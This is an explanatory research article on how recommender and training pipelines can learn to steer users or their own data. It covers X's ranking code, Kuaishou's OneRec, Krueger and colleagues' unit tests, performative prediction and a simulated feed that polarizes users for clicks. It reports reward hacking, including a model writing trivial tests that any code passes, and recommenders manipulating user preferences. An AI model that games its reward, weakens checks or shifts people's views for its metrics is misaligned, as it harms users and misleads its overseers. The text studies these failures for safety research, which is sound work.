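# Detecting Unintended Goal-Directed Optimization in Deployed Software Pipelines

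## What would count as unintended optimization in a software pipeline?

Unintended goal-directed optimization occurs when a software system improves a measured quantity by means its designers did not choose, or works towards an outcome they did not set. The concern applies mainly to systems that companies keep tuning on data from their users. Researchers have focused most on recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees, but pricing software and chatbots raise similar questions. Designers can specify what a system should improve, such as the number of posts that users click, but they can seldom specify every acceptable way of improving it. If people with narrow tastes are easier to please than people with broad ones, a system could end up doing well on its measure by narrowing people's tastes, even though nobody wrote code for that purpose.

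Behaviour counts as goal-directed when the outcome it tends to produce explains it well. Steering is the more specific case of choosing outputs because of how they will change users or the environment, and not only because they fit them now. Steering is hard to detect because a feed that steers its users can produce much the same engagement figures as one that follows their tastes. The definition of "the system" also matters, since a pipeline is a large production system in which several models, rules, data stores and tuning processes together produce an output such as a ranked feed. Each component or tuning process has its own objective, the quantity that engineers built it to raise or lower, and these objectives need not agree.

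### How a feed comes together

The "For You" feed of X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code. According to the overview X released in May (X, 2026), a request for a feed starts with the user's recent likes, replies and shares. The pipeline then collects candidate posts. Some come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. To find posts by strangers, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and a search picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number of candidates at about 1,700 per request for the 2025 version of the code. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from muted accounts.

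A ranking model scores what remains. It is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and for each post it estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering on the post, watching its video, blocking the author and reporting it. The pipeline adds these estimates up:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Other rules lower the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts by strangers. The highest-scoring posts go through a final check for spam and violence.

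The probabilities come from training, but the weights reflect a decision about how much a reply or a block is worth. X released its weights in August 2026, along with its filters and model configuration, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) records that the release cut the weight of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Platforms change such numbers often, as an analyst noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* after an earlier release in 2023. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each new version of the code, tracked the weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, against 0.708 for a like. If that reading is right, a 1 percent chance of "not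 interested" now cancels a 79 percent chance of a like. Two of the four increases in the size of the penalty were exactly 10 percent, and the latest was 5 percent. It looks as if a person or a tuning procedure is adjusting the weight in small steps, though the figures alone don't show which.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose main feeds have about 400 million daily users, long ran a similar sequence of stages, with hundreds of goals entering at different points. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a replacement. One large network reads a user's viewing history and generates codes for the videos to show, which combines retrieval and ranking into a single step. A second network, the reward model, replaces the hand-tuned formula with a single learned preference score for each pairing of user and video. Engineers still adjust by hand how much each kind of action counts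 when they train the reward model. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that candidates from the generative model account for 57 percent of the videos shown at Kwai Brazil, where separate ranking and re-ranking stages still follow the generative model.

### What each loop optimizes, and over what period

Serving a feed applies a policy, the rule a system uses to choose its output from what it observes, and involves no learning. X's policy consists of its models, weights and filters together. Optimization happens in the slower processes that change the policy, and the objectives of those processes cover different lengths of future time.

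| Loop | What it raises or lowers | How far ahead results count |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on logged behaviour | Lowers the error in predicted actions | The user's response to one item |
| Reinforcement learning | Raises the reward model's score | One recommended item |
| Changing the weights | Shifts the balance between kinds of action | Whatever period the staff examine |
| Hyperparameter search | Raises watch time and time in the app, at Kuaishou | The length of a live trial |
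| A/B tests before a launch | Raise time in the app and retention | Seven days, in Kuaishou's published tests |

Retraining is partly circular because a new policy learns from data that an earlier policy helped produce. Kuaishou's engineers first train OneRec on videos that the older recommender selected, then continue training it on live data, discarding the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time.

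In reinforcement learning, a system tries outputs, receives a number called a reward for each, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. When rewards arrive over time, designers usually discount them by multiplying each reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. With a factor of 0, only the immediate result of each output counts, and researchers call the training myopic. OneRec's published formula is myopic in this sense because it has no term for what the user does next week. The model generates up to 512 videos for a user, the reward model scores them, and the update favours those that score above the group's average.

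The selection around this training takes into account longer-term user behavior than the training itself does. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, such as the number of videos in the comparison group. Kuaishou's engineers tried groups of 128, 512 and 2,048 and judged them mainly by how long people in live trials watched and stayed in the app. Engineers then run an A/B test, which gives two versions of the system to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The test of *PROMISE* (2026), another Kuaishou system, ran for seven days with about 20 million users in each group, and users of the new version spent 0.12 percent more time in the app. The test of *Multi-Decoder OneRec* also counted how many users were still coming back on the seventh day.

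Hyperparameter search and A/B testing are outer loops, slower processes that select among the results of ordinary training. They matter to the question of steering because users can change a little over a week-long test. If a version made its users slightly more habitual in the first few days, the resulting gain later in the week would count in its favor, even though none of its components optimized for anything beyond the next video. This selection is weak, however, because a launch decision chooses between a few versions that engineers built for other reasons, whereas training adjusts hundreds of millions of parameters. Whether years of weak selection add up to anything like steering is an empirical question.

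Outsiders see little of these loops. X's overview describes how a feed is served but leaves out retraining, tuning and A/B tests. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the live system depended on a model, service, label list or setting missing from the release. The missing material included experiment configurations. The August 2026 release filled some of the gaps, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that nobody outside a company can confirm that it runs the code it discloses.

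### Two ways to a better click predictor

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a recommender whose objective is to predict what users will click. It can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

An invented example shows how similar the two can look. Suppose a service has 100 equally active users. Fifty are sports fans, whose clicks the system predicts correctly 90 percent of the time, and fifty are generalists, whose clicks it predicts correctly 50 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is 70 percent. If engineers find a pattern in the generalists' behaviour and raise accuracy on them to 60 percent, overall accuracy rises to 75 percent. Now suppose they find no pattern, but the feed fills up with sport and twenty generalists leave. Fifty of the remaining eighty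 users are fans, so overall accuracy still rises to 75 percent, although the system has not become better at predicting any single person. Overall accuracy could also rise without anyone leaving, if some generalists became fans.

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for this second kind of change, in which a system's own outputs change its input data. When a crash predictor trained in summer is first used in snow, its input data also changes, but this is not ADS because its predictions did not cause the snow.

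Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives, can be helpful or harmful. A collision alarm should change its own data, because drivers who hear it brake and avoid the predicted crash. Harmful ADS can also hurt the performance of the system that causes it. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had done well, but they had done well because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Doctors who relied on the rating and relaxed that treatment would harm patients and make the model's predictions worse. Any recommender that learns from its own logs probably causes some ADS, so finding it in a live system is only weak evidence of steering. It is more informative to find out whether the shift improves the system's score and whether the system behaves as it does for that reason.

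### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues describe an incentive as present, revealed or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner performs the behaviour.

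In the example of the 100 users, the incentive to drive generalists away is present because fans are easier to predict. It may well stay hidden from a myopic predictor, whose training registers one click at a time and not the link between a post and a departure weeks later. It is less hidden from an outer loop that compares whole training runs by their final accuracy, since the departures have happened by then and affect the score. Even so, there may be no run that pursues it, because working out which posts drive people away could be too difficult, or training could find easier gains instead. A familiar example of a present but hidden incentive in machine learning is that a model would score better if it had memorized the test answers. Engineers keep this incentive hidden by keeping the test set out of training.

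When a recommender does not drive people away in testing, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or the recommender may have been too small or too briefly trained to act on it as a successor will. Krueger and colleagues address this ambiguity by building environments so simple that a revealed incentive should affect behaviour. They also distinguish hiding an incentive from forbidding a behaviour. A feed with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident, but they consider this better than a feed with an incentive to keep tastes fixed, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

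A causal influence diagram helps identify a system's incentives. It is a graph of causes and effects that marks which variables are decisions and which are utilities, the quantities the decisions are chosen to increase. For the click predictor, the decision is which post to show. One arrow runs from this decision to today's click, and another runs to the user's interests and from there to tomorrow's click. The path through the user's interests leads to a utility only if tomorrow's click is one. In that case, changing the user's interests can increase total utility.

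A pipeline can therefore need more than one diagram. The diagram for the ranking model, with its one-item horizon, contains no path through the user's interests, but the diagram for a seven-day A/B test does. A path shows only that an incentive may be present, not whether a particular learning algorithm would find and use it. Krueger and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, who used such diagrams to identify incentives.

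### Four cases that look alike

Suppose that over a year the users of a feed spend more time on it while reading about a narrower range of subjects. There are at least four possible explanations.

The pipeline may be following its objective as intended. Perhaps the designers wanted a feed that learns what each person cares about and drops the rest, and users like it.

The narrowing may instead be a harmful side effect, which accompanies success on the objective without contributing to it. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes something close to a real example at Kuaishou. Without extra filters, OneRec showed considerably more material from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos. The engineers then lowered the reward for such videos whenever their share passed a set limit. Exposure to them fell by 9.59 percent, while watch time and time in the app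 held steady. This was an intervention, since the engineers changed part of the system themselves and observed the effects. The exposure they removed was apparently not needed to sustain either measure, but the result covers only that tenth or so.

A third possibility is that the pipeline reaches its designed objective by a means the designers did not want. Here narrowing users does contribute, because narrower users are easier to predict or to keep, and training or selection has favoured policies that narrow them. Kuaishou's report also contains a related but milder case. When the engineers switched OneRec to learning from its own latest outputs, the predicted chance that users would view a video, which served as the reward in that experiment, rose by 5.6 percent. Time in the app rose only from 1.51 to 1.56 percent above the old system. The engineers blame "slight reward hacking", which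 means raising the score without delivering what the score stands for. OneRec probably exploited a flaw in the reward, which did not require changing the users. Raising the score by making people more predictable would be the same kind of failure, but more troubling.

Last, the pipeline may behave as if it had a goal that no component was given. To show this, the feed would have to keep narrowing its users' interests even where doing so reduces clicks, watch time and retention, and a goal of narrowing them would have to predict its choices better than any stated objective does. A single observation of this kind would not be enough to distinguish a goal from a leftover habit, because a policy that learned to narrow users' interests when this raised those metrics will continue after conditions change, until someone retrains it. Neither X's published material nor Kuaishou's reports describe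 such a case.

No technical test separates intended success from a harmful side effect, because the distinction depends on what the designers meant and what counts as harm. Audits of live platforms can measure the harm, mostly without access to the training loops. Experiments are better suited to detecting when a system pursues its goal by unwanted means. Researchers can give a learner the opportunity to benefit from auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) and see whether it does, or train the same recommender with and without the power to affect its users and compare the two policies. They can use causal influence diagrams to identify where such a comparison is worth making. To test whether a system has a goal that nobody assigned, researchers need formal definitions of an agent, scores for how well a goal predicts behaviour, and searches inside the trained model for a representation of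 the goal.

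## Can a change in training make a system exploit its influence on its own data?

A change in training can make a system exploit its influence on its own data in small simulated environments. Krueger and colleagues took learners that ignored their influence on their future data and added an outer loop that selected among them, without changing the objective. Many of the learners then accepted worse immediate results to get easier data later. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues first presented the idea at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. Since then, one line of work has studied how robust short-sighted training is, and another, performative prediction, has worked out the mathematics of models that change their own data.

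### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training, which engineers normally use to tune hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model). *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method. Several learners train side by side, each with its own hyperparameters. After a fixed number of ordinary training steps, called the interval, the version that Krueger and colleagues used does the following:

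1. It scores every learner on the chosen performance measure.
2. It overwrites the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
3. It makes small random changes to every learner's hyperparameters and leaves the parameters alone.

In most hyperparameter searches, the software picks a setting, waits for a run to finish and compares results, so the search affects the model's parameters only indirectly. Population-based training instead copies the parameters themselves between learners many times within one run, resuming training after each copy. If one learner happens to find a policy that makes its own data easier, that policy can spread directly to the others.

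*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population based training as greedy, since it favours whichever learner is currently ahead, even when that leads to worse performance later in training. Any steering the method produces therefore comes from repeated selection on current scores rather than from planning ahead.

### A predictor that can quiet its own data

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", or small checks of a single behaviour. Each test offers an intended way to do well and another that relies on auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). A learner fails if it uses the second.

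In the supervised test, a predictor receives no input and guesses two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both are random with an average of 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² in hidden state 1 and 0 in hidden state 0. The next state is 0 if the predictor's guess for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The penalty is the squared error.

The best immediate guess is 0 for both numbers, whatever the state. With σ² = 1, a predictor that always makes this guess has an expected squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 per step. If a predictor instead always guesses slightly above 0.5 for y₂, its error on y₂ rises to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but y₁ is then always exactly 0 and adds no error, so the total is 1.25 per step. Each bad guess adds 0.25 to the current step's error and removes 1 from the next step's, so steering reduces total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

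Ordinary training cannot take into account the lower error that a steadier y₁ brings later. After each example, it adjusts the guesses in the direction that would have reduced the error on that example, which on average pulls the guess for y₂ back towards 0. The baseline learners therefore passed the test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations, the learners often failed, with guesses for y₂ above 0.5.

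### Cooperating with one's past self

The second test uses reinforcement learning and a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
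| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 but lowers the reward at the next step by 1, whichever action the learner then takes. A learner that always defects receives −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates receives 0. With a discount factor above 0.5, cooperation would be the better policy, and learning it would be acceptable. Krueger and colleagues set the factor to 0, so the training is myopic and a learner that behaves as intended should defect. They count a learner as failing if it cooperates more often than it defects.

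The policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting. The inner loop trains it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when they have brought more reward. Without an outer loop, learners almost always passed by defecting. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, learners often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the interval short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that already cooperates, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

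Only the procedure around the learners changed. Population-based training scored them by their reward on the final step of each interval, so the score did not explicitly add up rewards over time.

### Time scale and correlation

Krueger and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that an outer loop works over a longer time scale than the training inside it. A learner that has cooperated for ten steps earns 0 on the tenth, while one that has defected throughout earns −1/2, so even a score taken from the last step reflects what the learner did earlier. To isolate this cause, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that ran REINFORCE on the summed reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

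But population-based training also produced cooperation with an interval of one step. The second proposed cause, correlation between the present action and the present state, could explain this. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is more likely to be in the favourable state. Selection on the present reward therefore favours that learner, even though its present action didn't create the state.

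Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0, and an outer loop that acts after every step. One learner switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces a second learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, but the first learner earns −1/2 because it also defected the step before. If the example continued under the same rules, both defectors would earn −1/2 one step later while the other three still earned 0. The outer loop would then start replacing defectors with cooperators, and defection would disappear within a few steps. Cooperation would spread less easily, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 at first and would be replaced next. So it probably matters that the learners in the experiment began with mixed policies.

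Correlation can also cause failure without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues ran it with a discount factor of 0 and 10 percent random exploration. If the two states were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its previous action gets most of its data from cases where the previous and present actions match. In those cases the reward is −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so cooperating gets the higher estimate.

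In three of the five runs shown in detail, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that includes those five, 10 failed in this way, and the cooperation persisted when runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The failures depended on a special start, in which each learner was placed in the cooperative state and given one invented memory of defecting and receiving a reward of −1/2. Without a start of this kind, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment is good evidence that setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is not a reliable guide to how often the problem would arise by itself.

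A later theorem helps explain why the estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal in these runs, at about −0.07. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners of this type in environments that respond to the learner's policy. They proved that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are best given that the learner follows that policy. Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable here, because a learner that always cooperates would gain 1/2 by defecting. They also found cases in which the learner normally can't converge at all.

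If their result carries over to Krueger and colleagues' game, where the environment responds to the last action, the cooperating learners had not settled on cooperation and were probably cycling. In such a cycle, an occasional defection earns a high reward and raises the learner's estimate of the value of defecting. Repeated defections then earn −1/2 each and lower that estimate, so the learner goes back to cooperating. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes the theorem as a reason to build learners that evaluate whole policies more directly, instead of only learning the value of each action in an environment assumed to be fixed.

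### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article to see whether the unit tests predict anything about recommenders. At each step the simulation draws a user, choosing more loyal types more often. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the user will click and puts one type at the top of the page. The user then clicks according to their interests.

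Two rules change the audience after every visit. The first makes the user's type more or less loyal depending on how much it likes the top article, which imitates how people leave a service that doesn't suit them. The second slightly raises the user type's interest in that type of article, whichever article was on top. This imitates the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

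The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds and 20 learners in each trial. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate learners. It didn't adjust hyperparameters, so copying alone caused the differences. Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner. Their user base and their users' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. In most runs, a single type of user dominated the site's user base after a few hundred steps.

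A recommender that learns quickly will shift its audience quickly even if nothing selects for the shift, because it soon gets better at putting popular articles on top. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the shift at equal levels of accuracy. Learners under population-based training caused less shift than the baseline below 60 percent accuracy and more above it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive. In some runs, however, the shift could have come first, since a narrower audience is easier to predict and may have raised a learner's accuracy past 60 percent.

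Krueger and colleagues wrote the environment's rules so that every recommendation changes the audience. The experiment shows that an outer loop can add to such changes where they occur, but because the changes were built in, it can't show that real readers change in this way or at this speed. This effect also depended on the settings, and held when user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

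### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next acts.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Population-based training compares learners with one another, so a learner that cooperates lowers its own score and raises a rival's. Cooperation fell to near the baseline in most settings, but it still occurred up to 20 percent of the time with ten learners and an interval of one step. The remedy also worked for Q-learning, where no learner ended up mostly cooperating.

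Swapping failed in the news simulation. It had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift under population-based training, and it made learning harder for recommenders without the outer loop. This is probably because the copies diverge. They all start with the same audience but may later serve mostly different types of user, so a learner's predictions are repeatedly out of date when it moves between them. Real groups of users would diverge too, so swapping would probably work best where the shift is small and engineers need it least.

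*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) returned to myopia with language models. An overseer judges how useful each step will be later, and training bases the model's reward on that judgement and the immediate result, but not on what actually happens afterwards. The paper proves that this removes the instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards, meaning that the model can no longer raise its training reward by influencing them.

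In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. With the same rewards but a one-step horizon, the model scored lower in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

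Myopic training was fragile here too. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes in another task, by having a frozen copy of the model finish it and scoring the result, multi-step cheating returned. The approval signal now carried information about later consequences, much as an outer loop does in the unit tests. Choosing the best of many myopically trained models by their results over a whole task might have the same effect, though Farquhar and colleagues did not test this. Their method also does not prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. Recommenders that companies openly train for long-term reward are not myopic in the first place.

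### Stable points and optima

Research on performative prediction models the same feedback mathematically. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from the fact that a prediction can change what it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is called performative because it performs an action instead of describing one.

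Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The performative risk of a model is its loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = R(θ, θ)

A model with the lowest possible performative risk is performatively optimal. Companies usually retrain instead, fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced:

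θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes R(θₜ, θ)

Here the data stay fixed while θ varies, so the calculation does not account for how the new model will change the data. If retraining returns the same model, that model is performatively stable.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. (They also include a second kind of coin that mirrors this one.) Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. There, the forecast matches the true probability of 75 percent, so the stable model is perfectly calibrated, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal θ is one third, which gives a forecast of 83.3 percent when the true probability is 76.7 percent. Its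 expected squared error is lower, at about 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

When does retraining settle? Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable point by at least a factor of εβ/γ. They also show that dropping any one of these assumptions allows examples in which retraining never settles. Where the loss doesn't change too fast with the data, stable and optimal models also lie close together, at a distance proportional to ε.

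The first unit test fits this framework if each predictor stays in use long enough for the one-step delay not to matter. Whatever predictor is running, y₁ and y₂ both average 0, so a new predictor fitted to the data guesses 0 for both. Retraining reaches this honest predictor in one round and stays there, so it is stable. Its performative risk is 2. A predictor that steers the data by guessing just above 0.5 for y₂ has a risk close to 1.25, but it isn't stable, because the next round of retraining would return the guess to 0. Raising σ² can make the gap in risk as large as one likes. With σ² = 100, the honest predictor's risk is 101 and the steering predictor's is still about 1.25. The guarantee that stable and optimal models are close doesn't apply, since the data change abruptly when the guess for y₂ crosses 0.5.

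*Performative Power* (2022) puts the distinction in general form by splitting the performative risk in two, with φ standing for an earlier model:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Supervised learning on past data can reduce only the first term. Reducing the term in brackets means changing the data, which is steering. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) treats learning and steering as the field's two mechanisms, and links steering to the power a platform has over its participants.

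Population-based training changes which improvements are rewarded, because it scores each learner on data that the learner's own predictions have helped to shape. That score estimates the performative risk, so selecting on it rewards improvements in either term of the split. An A/B test does this too, though far more weakly, when it scores each version on the people who have been using it.

### Steering by design, and retraining under strong influence

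Some researchers minimize performative risk directly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which searching for the optimum is manageable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, lists methods that estimate how performative risk changes with the model's parameters and adjust them to reduce it. A company that used one of these methods on a recommender would be training it to exploit its influence on its own data, whether or not the engineers thought of it that way.

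Such a search is hard. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one can check that a model is stable by retraining it on its own data, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would have changed the world. The search is also statistically difficult. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case it considers, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them, so an app could look accurate on its existing users and be wrong about new ones.

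Two recent papers study models whose influence is too strong for the 2020 theorem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just past the convergence threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as the problems in PPAD, a class with no known efficient general method. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this difficulty by allowing a random mixture of models. It starts from any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model on the same data. A mixture of the models this learner produces is approximately stable however people respond to the predictions, and it becomes more stable over time.

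In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. A model that retrains only on the latest data flips between 0 and 1 forever. One that retrains on all past data hovers around 0.5, and its average loss approaches that of the best constant prediction. Farina and Perdomo think results like this explain why common algorithms tend to prevent runaway feedback. These results are also relevant to steering, because the benchmark in a no-regret guarantee uses the data the learner actually received, so the learner gets no credit for making those data easier to predict. In the first unit test, a stable mixture would have to guess close to 0 for y₂ almost all the time.

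Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong influence in a model of watch time. A video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, since the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. If each extra predicted minute adds two real ones, predictions roughly double with every round of plain retraining. Hardt adds regularization, a penalty on large predictions, and proves that a strong enough penalty makes retraining converge. If promotion affects all videos equally, the final predictions are proportional to quality, so they rank the videos correctly even though their level is wrong.

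The ranking can go wrong when some videos respond to promotion more than others. Suppose two videos of equal quality would each get one minute of watch time without promotion. Promotion adds two minutes to the first for every minute predicted, and adds nothing to the second. With a penalty of 4 in Hardt's formula, their predictions settle at 1/3 and 1/5 of a minute. The platform therefore favours the video that is easier to promote, although no part of the process selected for influence. An auditor who saw only the final ranking could easily mistake this for steering.

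Hardt also shows how to use three successive versions of a model to measure the influence. In the example of the video that responds to promotion, predictions that start from zero go to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312. The second change is 0.4 times the first, and multiplying this by one plus the penalty gives 2, the number of real minutes that each predicted minute adds. This measures how strongly the system shifts its own data, not whether it exploits the shift. The calculation also assumes that quality and influence stay constant between versions. If either drifts, as on any service where the videos and the audience keep changing, the ratio reflects the drift as well as the feedback.

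## Do recommenders trained for long-term reward learn to change users' preferences?

Recommenders trained for long-term reward learn to change users' preferences in simulations where such changes increase their reward. Nobody has shown whether deployed recommenders do the same, and the published accounts of the best-documented ones lack the comparison needed to tell. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, myopic learners mostly needed population-based training before they steered. The recommenders discussed here don't need such an outer loop, because their designers reward them directly for what users do many recommendations later.

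### The path through the user

Once later clicks count, a recommendation can earn reward along two paths:

```
today's post ──→ today's click ──→ reward today
     │
     └──→ later preferences ──→ later clicks ──→ later reward
```

The lower path can give the recommender an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences, which means that its decision can raise utility by way of its effect on them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined this property with a counterfactual. Take a policy that earns as much utility as possible. Then ask what it would have earned if the user's preferences had developed as they would after some other post d, with everything else following from the post the policy really chose. The incentive exists if, for every such optimal policy,

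E[U, with preferences as after d] ≠ E[U]

where U is total utility and E stands for its expected value.

Suppose the best policy shows someone angry political posts and gets six later clicks on average. If the same person had the opinions they would hold after a week of gardening posts, the policy would get only five. The sixth click depends on the change in opinions, so there is an incentive to change them. If the policy got six clicks either way, the posts might still change the person's opinions, but the change would not increase the reward.

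Everitt and colleagues also proved a graphical rule for when this incentive is possible. Some choice of numbers for the diagram will create the incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. The rule does not measure how strong the incentive is, and whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applied this analysis to media feeds. It represented the user's real interests in the diagram separately from the clicks that the system records. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to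 click on an article about federal politics next. A diagram with only the recorded clicks would leave out the user's interests, which are the variable that steering acts on.

### Thirty political posts

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation in which a recommender chooses among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. It makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. The recommender's only inputs are the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number the user clicked from each source.

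There are five types of user. A "strong left" user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of all others. A "moderate left" user clicks on 30 percent of left-wing posts, 25 percent of centrist posts and 10 percent of right-wing posts. The two right-wing types mirror these, and a centrist user clicks on 40 percent of centrist posts and 20 percent of posts from each side.

One rule allows some of these users' preferences to change. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the result capped at 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

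They trained the recommender with Q-learning on users drawn at random, then ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. They chose basic Q-learning over the neural-network version common in industry because it provably converges to the best policy. With a neural network, a harmless result might have meant that training had failed to find a harmful, higher-reward policy.

With left-wing users, the learned policy had three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the users' responses helped identify their type. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users clicked on only a tenth of them. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked more often than at the start. With right-wing users, the policy followed the same stages with left-wing and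 right-wing posts swapped.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise a strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75. Compared with showing left-wing posts throughout, the recommender loses 8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.4 expected clicks on those eight posts. It then gains 15 × (0.75 − 0.4) = 5.25 expected clicks over the next fifteen left-wing posts.

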